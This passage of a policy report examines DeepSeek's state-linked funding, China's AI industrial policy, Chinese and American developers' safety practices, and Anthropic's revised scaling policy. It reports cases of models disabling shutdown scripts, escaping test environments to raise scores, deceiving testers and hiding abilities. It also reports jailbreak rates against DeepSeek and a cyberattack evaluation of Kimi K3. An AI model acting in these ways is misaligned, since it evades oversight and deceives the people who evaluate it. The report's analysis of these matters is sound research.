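| Citic Securities | 2–8 | 1.9–7.6% | 7.7% |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 7.5 | 7.1% | 7.2% |

The shares listed in the registry are all slightly higher than the reported amounts imply. That would happen if about 1 billion yuan of the total did not pass through the vehicle. The state AI fund invested 1 billion yuan in this round too, so it may have bought shares directly again.

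China Mobile and Citic Securities, both of which the report counts as state investors, together supplied about 16 billion yuan. For the state's share to reach 27%, the remaining state investors must have supplied about 12 billion. They include China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life, which reportedly invested between 2 and 8 billion each. The 27% is therefore plausible, and the registry independently supports more than half of it. The exact share depends on which investors count as part of the state. The chipmaker SMIC, for example, is state-owned and also invested, but nobody has published the amount.

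The state investors' 27% share of the round amounts to just under 5% of DeepSeek, because the vehicle owns only 17.3% of the company. Liang would still have about two-thirds if he neither bought nor sold shares after August. It is unclear whether the new investors can vote.

The state AI fund invested the same amount in both rounds, so nearly all the increase came from state-controlled companies. This fits a wider change that DiPippo and colleagues describe, in which the Chinese government spends less from its own budget and spreads the cost of industrial policy across firms. But China Mobile already used DeepSeek's models and may have had commercial reasons to invest, and no report on the round describes an order from Beijing.

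DeepSeek could probably have managed without the state investors. It increased its fundraising target at least twice during talks with investors, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Over both rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies about 42%.

### What the money can buy

DeepSeek needs so much money mainly to buy chips. While it was raising the second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to a report relayed by 凤凰网. That is more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent the entire round on these servers, it could buy about 5,500, or 44,000 chips. At the price in most countries, the same money would buy more than 27,000 servers.

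The increase of about 27% only partly explains why DeepSeek doubled the round. The company also wanted reserves in case investors lost confidence in AI. Shares in its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) had already fallen sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell.

DeepSeek's two rounds total about $23 billion, around a seventh of what Anthropic had raised by June 2026. The difference in computing power is probably even larger because of chip prices in China.

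American export controls are one cause of those prices, along with a worldwide shortage of memory chips. *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, explains that limits on chip sales keep the best processors from Chinese developers, while limits on manufacturing equipment make it harder for Chinese companies to produce their own. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative, but they lag behind Nvidia's in performance and output. By mid-2025 developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware.

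DeepSeek has since made progress with domestic chips. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's processors, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. This does not show that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia, because training a model is a different task from running one. Chinese firms have also stockpiled chips, smuggled them and built data centres abroad. The US government has relaxed one restriction by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

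Sun argues that export controls increase the Chinese state's influence over developers. When foreign chips become scarce, firms need more domestic computing power, which the state subsidises. They then adapt their software to it, which makes it harder to switch away and gives them more reason to follow the government's priorities. Sun adds that this works only while domestic chips are good enough to train competitive models.

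DeepSeek's history partly supports the argument. It took state capital as chips became more expensive, and it has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to powerful models. But private investors supplied most of the money, and DeepSeek's demand for Nvidia servers suggests that subsidised domestic computing is not yet an adequate substitute.

### China's wider support for AI

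State equity is a small part of Chinese industrial policy for AI. RAND describes four other kinds of help:

- **Investment funds.** One state-led fund has $8.2 billion for AI start-ups.
- **Pooled computing power.** The planned national computing grid would connect public and private data centres.
- **Local subsidies.** Cities give firms vouchers towards the cost of computing.
- **State laboratories.** Local governments back institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which do basic research and train researchers.

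RAND expects this support to speed up Chinese AI, especially through research, talent, subsidised computing and help with applications. But it attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies and regards state support as a useful addition to an already strong sector. It forecasts that China will remain at least a close second to the United States. These are expert judgements, since nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the support.

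RAND finds the clearest waste in computing policy, because government programmes allocate AI chips to companies inefficiently. *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan, 2025), by the RAND study's lead author, adds that poorly built data centres have also harmed the computing grid. Developers short of chips also face a conflict between two government goals. They can improve their models quickly on foreign hardware or spend time adapting to domestic hardware that will withstand sanctions.

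ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that government guidance funds, which channel state capital into favoured industries, have gathered 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments over two decades. That total covers many industries besides AI. DiPippo and colleagues found that corruption, short time horizons and rules tying money to particular places had weakened the local funds. The short horizons matter because patience is supposed to be one of a state investor's main advantages over a private one.

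Local vouchers are too small to make much difference to a frontier developer. Sun reports that Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, budgets 250 million yuan a year for them, enough for about 13 B300 servers at the latest price. A development zone in Beijing pays each firm at most 20 million yuan, roughly the cost of one server. It refunds 40% of computing costs on domestic chips and 30% on others, which also steers firms towards Chinese hardware. The vouchers are probably more useful to small companies that build applications. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes such wide adoption of AI as a central aim of Chinese policy.

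### Moonshot and Zhipu

DeepSeek's reliance on its founder is unusual, and its main Chinese rivals took state capital earlier or in larger proportions. WireScreen's figures date from August 2026, before DeepSeek's second round:

| Company | Founders' share | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders who act together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

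Moonshot's list of direct shareholders includes no government body. WireScreen found eighteen government bodies with indirect stakes by tracing the owners of the funds and partnerships on the list. The largest, with 7.4%, is the national social security fund, which may only want a good return. The 18.1% state stake in Moonshot therefore does not show that the government has more influence there than at Zhipu, which depends on public-sector customers.

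The 18.1% and DeepSeek's 27% also measure different things. The 18.1% is a share of a company, while the 27% is a share of one funding round. WireScreen counts state enterprises separately from government bodies, whereas state-controlled companies provided most of the 27%.

### The size of the American lead

The American lead is large in computing power and much smaller in the quality of the best models. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That figure counts clusters by location, and a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country. The analyst Lennart Heim, whose work Sun cites, puts the American advantage in total computing capacity at about ten to one. He also notes that training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's capacity, so China can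 build competitive models despite having far less capacity to serve customers.

Model rankings give a more direct comparison. In July 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September it was ninth, as Chan and Castillo reported for the Associated Press. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken it.

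A rank shows the order of models but not the distance between them. The lag in months is the time since an American developer first released a model as good as the best Chinese one. Only two models were ahead of Kimi K3 in July, and both dated from around June, so the lag was no more than about two months. If no better Chinese model had appeared by mid-September, the lag would have grown to about three months. A lag measured this way grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then shrinks suddenly, so a single reading can mislead.

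Because Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, the same estimate also roughly measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It covers only released models' performance on the ranking's tests, and American companies may have better models that they have not yet released.

Chinese developers may be close to the frontier partly because they copy American models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training one model to imitate the answers of another. Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their users' requests to Claude. The Chinese government rejects the allegations and says that many AI companies use distillation. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers may find it easier to stay just behind the frontier than to move ahead of it, while American companies pay for research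 that helps their competitors.

### Cheap models and private firms' prices

An open-weight model puts pressure on prices because any cloud company can download it and offer it to customers. Competition between those companies drives the price towards the cost of running the model. A developer that keeps its model private has to earn enough to cover research and testing as well as running costs.

DeepSeek also charges very little for its own service. In 2026 it made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent. The Decoder calculated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then cost about 11 times as much as V4 Pro for input text and 35 times as much for output text. Without the discount, GPT-5.5 would still have cost nearly three times as much for input and nearly nine times as much for output. These are prices per unit of text, so the difference in cost per task will be smaller if V4 Pro uses more text to do the same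 work.

A safety tax of 6% makes little difference when price gaps are this wide. An American developer that charges 11 times as much as DeepSeek would still charge more than 10 times as much if it abandoned all safety work. Its customers buy on quality rather than price, so the greater danger to its safety work is that it loses its lead in quality and has to cut costs of every kind.

DeepSeek was already undercutting its competitors when Liang and High-Flyer were its only funders, so state equity cannot explain its low prices. War on the Rocks attributes the low prices to competition among Chinese firms, whose price wars have destroyed profit margins across the industry. State capital could still help DeepSeek keep prices low for longer, but so far its investors seem to want the opposite, and some have pressed it to find more ways to charge users.

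Shares in two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, fell when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. The Straits Times described a widely shared chart with a "DeepSeek death zone" for competitors that are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek. Z.ai's shares fell even though it has state investors and many public-sector customers.

DeepSeek has gained paying customers. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue, one month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from $12 million at the end of 2025 to $500 million in August 2026 and $1 billion in September. Part of the last increase came from a price rise in late summer. The company has also won customers in the United States and other foreign markets, according to The Straits Times.

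Much of this growth may have come from new buyers, or from companies that use a cheap model for simple tasks and an expensive one for hard tasks. It does not show that customers have left American developers, whose revenue was also rising quickly. Revenue also understates how much people use DeepSeek. At the discounted price, a dollar spent on V4 Pro bought as much text as $11 to $35 spent on GPT-5.5, and companies that run the model on their own servers pay DeepSeek nothing. Tracking the same customers' spending and use over time would show clearly whether they had switched.

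In October 2026 the US government banned its agencies from using DeepSeek, according to headlines in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. The ban protects American developers' sales to the government, but private companies can still choose DeepSeek's cheaper model.

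## Safety practice at Chinese and American developers

The evidence does not clearly show that state backing lowers safety standards. It does not show that Chinese developers with more state money are less careful than those with less, and it only partly supports the claim that private American developers are more careful than Chinese ones. The leading American developers publish far more about their models' dangers than Chinese firms do, but xAI, which is also private and American, scores worse on safety than some of its Chinese competitors.

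### What Chinese law requires before release

China's main binding rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. The measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

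TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, set out the details of the assessment in 2024. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. They then test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of those questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help build weapons or escape human control.

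Other binding rules also focus on how people use AI. For example, new rules on human-like chatbots ban virtual partners and relatives for children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that Chinese law mainly governs applications and does not require developers to assess the risks of a model's capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. *Local detours on a narrow path* quotes a 2025 survey by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, that called enforcement "selective and uneven".

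Controls on political content are a poor guide to a developer's work on catastrophic risk, because a chatbot can refuse every banned political question and still help a criminal attack a computer network.

### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk much more directly. The committee published it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its list of risks includes models that gain system access without permission, deceive their testers or hide their abilities. It also describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores.

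The 2025 version already warned that AI might one day compete with humans for control. The new version pays more attention to robots and to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It adds five grades of risk and more detailed plans for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, companies should give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions.

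None of this is binding. The Carnegie Endowment considered the 2025 version useful mainly as a sign of official thinking and possible future standards, and SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties linked to capability in the new one. TC260 also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk. The document covers both political and catastrophic risks, so a Chinese official who promises to make AI safe may mean either.

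Some of the guidance may become law. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, also directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He has called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (*AI Safety in China #26*).

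China's official counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes has a narrower role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models. Other Chinese institutions run tests, and one state-backed body has since extended its benchmark to cover frontier risks and agents.

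### How independent experts grade the companies

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. An A is worth 4 points, and a score below about 0.7 is an F. The table includes risk assessment, one of the Chinese firms' weakest areas, and current harms, their strongest:

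| | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American firms average 1.78 on safety and the three Chinese firms 0.74, a gap of about one point. But two of the American firms, Anthropic and xAI, are two points apart. A safety-focused American firm therefore has less careful competitors at home as well as in China.

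Z.ai and Alibaba do better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which include privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. Chinese law regulates both. The two Chinese firms fail on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities. Chinese law does not require this testing. The reviewers thought the Chinese firms' ratings largely reflected regulation rather than their own initiative.

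The index measures openness as well as safety practices. Companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A firm that does neither loses marks even if its models are no more dangerous than its competitors'.

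The highest grade was only a C+. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work and its retreat from a promise to pause development. They gave no company higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human survival.

### Tests of the models themselves

Government testers can examine a model without relying on what its developer publishes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found censorship and security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in American companies' success, so independent confirmation is useful.

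DeepSeek's technical papers report that users could get round its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* The project's researchers also got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's website, using a simple technique that OpenAI had blocked long before. Alibaba's Qwen chatbot failed the same test. These trials were informal and uncontrolled, but they show that the weakness was not confined to copies others had downloaded and altered.

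The newest government comparison is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), last updated in August. The British and American institutes asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in browser software.

| | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
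|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Browser tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The results therefore compare capabilities fairly but do not show how much better the American safeguards work. The simulated network had no defenders, but Kimi K3's one complete attack still suggests that it could break into a small, badly protected company network if given initial access.

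### How much the companies disclose

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

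SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The 3.6% may also exaggerate the problem, because a count of releases can include many small variants of one model. A count limited to each company's most capable models would be more useful.

Of the 13 leading Chinese developers in Concordia AI's 2025 survey, nine had published technical reports and three had included specific safety results. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or on loss of control, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025). Yet 17 Chinese companies had signed a pledge in December 2024 to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses. Chinese institutions also published more papers on frontier safety, going from about 11 to 26 a month within a year.

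Concordia also tests models from developers around the world. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

Companies may run tests that they never publish. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that companies in China must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its model had found, but later removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Some of the measured gap between Chinese and American developers may therefore reflect differences in how much they disclose. American law does not guarantee public disclosure of incidents either,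 though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several.

### Why Chinese developers say they do less

Many Chinese engineers think their models are not yet powerful enough to threaten humanity. They believe they are months behind the United States, and some regard catastrophe as a distant concern, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that people at American companies "may see more dangerous things". A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China #24*).

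*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at a Shanghai AI conference in July. Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already found burdensome. Several argued that American chip controls make AI less safe because a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly.

Chinese officials deny that they neglect AI safety. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China gives equal weight to development and security, and that safeguards must keep AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)). But the government's list of dangers differs from the American one. When the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in September, his concerns included political and ideological security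 as well as cyberattacks, according to The New Indian Express' *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

Trailing the leading American models is a weak reason for Chinese developers to do less safety testing. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind those models, a longer lag than model rankings suggest for Kimi K3 (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). American developers were already publishing tests for dangerous capabilities eight months before that evaluation. If models of that strength needed testing in the United States, similar models need it in China.

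The chip argument is more plausible for expensive tests than for basic safeguards. Chips cost far more in China, so each hour of testing means giving up more training, but blocking a well-known jailbreak should need little computing power. DeepSeek has also raised about $23 billion since June, so it can probably afford more safety work than it could in 2025.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, calling the Chinese firms' reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". China Media Project argued that local governments and businesses often put growth ahead of safety despite strict rules. It cited a Chinese company whose self-driving test car hit two pedestrians within months of the company entering the business. The accident is limited evidence about AI laboratories, but it shows that written rules don't reliably indicate careful practice.

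### Ownership, distance, open weights and law

State ownership does not explain the differences well. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak in 2025, before it had any known government shareholder, and its F grade rests on evidence from before or around the time the state fund first bought shares. Z.ai has state investors and many public-sector customers, yet it scored slightly higher than Alibaba and well above DeepSeek. Moonshot, which the institute did not grade, had more state capital than Z.ai or DeepSeek and also had weak safeguards. With so few companies, a small effect of ownership could easily go unnoticed.

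The Chinese government can influence companies it does not own. It has pressed developers to catch up with the United States, and it sets the tests they must run. State backing in this wider sense may reduce work on catastrophic risk, but it would do so at every Chinese developer, including private ones.

Distance from the frontier fits the evidence better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the most capable models and also the three highest safety grades. Chinese firms have started to take more precautions as their models improve. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. xAI is an exception. Its newest model had overtaken Kimi K3 in the rankings by September, but its safety grade was still an F.

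Open-weight release explains part of the weakness in safeguards. *Red Lines* (2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can weaken or remove its protections, and the developer cannot repair every copy, as TC260 acknowledges. Developers therefore gain less from building safeguards. Open-weight release does not explain missing tests or safety plans, which an open-weight developer can publish as easily as any other. Arguably, it should publish them sooner because it cannot recall the model.

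Law is most useful for explaining what Chinese firms choose to work on. They do comparatively well where the government sets requirements and badly where it does not. Law explains less about Western companies. Mistral, a French company, has the lowest score of all even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws, and the leading American firms began testing for dangerous capabilities before any law required it.

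China's planned mandatory standard for agents could help separate these explanations. If every Chinese developer improved after the standard took effect, regardless of its ownership or how capable its models were, that would suggest law is the main cause. The standard would also protect a careful Chinese developer from the disadvantage of being the only one to test. American firms have no such protection when they do more than the law requires.

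## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and one reason it gave was that rivals might continue if it paused. The policy's successive versions are therefore unusually direct evidence of how competitive pressure affects a safety-focused firm.

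### The promise of 2023

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) described the original policy as a set of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models that would need them were still several generations away.

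Anthropic would have had to pause only if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The rule's first major test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. It later described the cost as reasonable. Also in May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse was more likely to come from users bypassing the filters than from a stolen model.

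By early 2026 Anthropic was close to another threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later, when the old rules were about to become more demanding. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the requirement, since it had already published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6.

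The promise also had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI (Williams and Freund, 2026). In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second version, of October 2024, it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The policy therefore allowed for competition sixteen months before version 3.0.

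### What replaced it

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| If AI could... | Anthropic plans to... | Leading developers should make a strong argument that... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
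| help expert teams make novel weapons of these kinds | apply equally strong safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | well-resourced groups are not significantly more likely to cause one either |
| sabotage important work and so make a later catastrophe more likely | publish its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk | their AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | improve security, record-keeping and testing, and get outside review | the danger is low even from state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself |

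Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Security is the clearest example. Anthropic used to present roughly RAND's fourth security level, which would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers, as its own future standard. It now only recommends that level for the industry. This matters for competition with state-backed developers because a government that stole a model could give it to a domestic company. That company would catch up without paying for the research, and Anthropic would lose the lead that might have given it time for safety work.

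Two new kinds of publication are meant to make up for the weaker promises. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals. A goal set in February 2026 was for Anthropic to become at least as good at getting past its own weapons filters as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic marked this goal complete in October, almost three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed it, but the company judged the result itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

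Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses at length whether its models might have hidden harmful goals, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. The policy automatically requires outside review only when a report covers a model above the highest research threshold and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will in effect be evaluating itself.

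### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety promises that bind a firm only if its rivals meet a stated condition. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research could plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and efficiency together would normally improve 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement, or two years' progress in one.

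The first commitment applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation ends as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The appendix does not define "soon" or "significant" in months. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, so Anthropic would have struggled to claim a significant lead then.

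The second promise applies when competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic must have strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs. The promise would not apply if even one developer at the frontier were careless, though careless developers far behind the frontier would not affect it.

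The third promise requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better than Anthropic's own and would cost no more to adopt. It also covers less capable models, but does not require any delay.

Together, the commitments produce the following results:

| Situation | Does Appendix A require a delay? |
|---|---|
| No highly capable model exists or is imminent | No |
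| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Competitors are close, and all have strong safety measures | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless or Anthropic cannot tell | No |

The last row describes the situation in which a race to the bottom is most likely. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The actual condition is weaker, because doubt about what competitors will soon develop is enough to remove the obligation, even if none of them has released anything.

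Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on risk and release. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to help keep the company to its public mission. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. No outsider has to confirm Anthropic's judgement of how far ahead it is or how safe its competitors are. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

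### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Allowed the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons |
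| 3.4 (8 July) | Redefined the research threshold again, required Anthropic to disclose redactions, and guaranteed at least 200 employees the full Risk Report instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The three commitments in Appendix A kept the same wording throughout, but changes to the research threshold affect when the first two apply. Version 3.1 clarified that AI meets the pace test only if it doubles the pace of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, the test is also not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without triggering Appendix A, unless it could replace the entire research staff.

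Other changes strengthened oversight. The trust gained real powers over outside review, and by version 3.4 Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. That sentence makes a pause easier to justify but does not oblige the company to do anything.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others continued, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

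Anthropic also said that some of its original hopes had failed. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. The US government had been slow to act on safety. Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve. RAND says its highest security level is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

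The argument is most convincing for impossible safeguards. A company that waited for one would stop indefinitely, and its rivals would overtake it. A two-month pause to finish a filter would do much less harm, since the company could keep selling its existing models and studying the unreleased one. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise for both short and long pauses. Anthropic has since shown that it can accept some restraint on its own. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

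A firm that pauses might also keep more influence than Anthropic's argument suggests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, when OpenAI had the strongest model. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a competitor's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, but accepts that it also works to some extent for others.

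Amodei bases his account on his own experience, and he has an interest in defending the strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's position at the frontier also encourages rivals to build more powerful AI faster. If a company in second place can still improve its rivals' safety practices, the case for staying in front is weaker.

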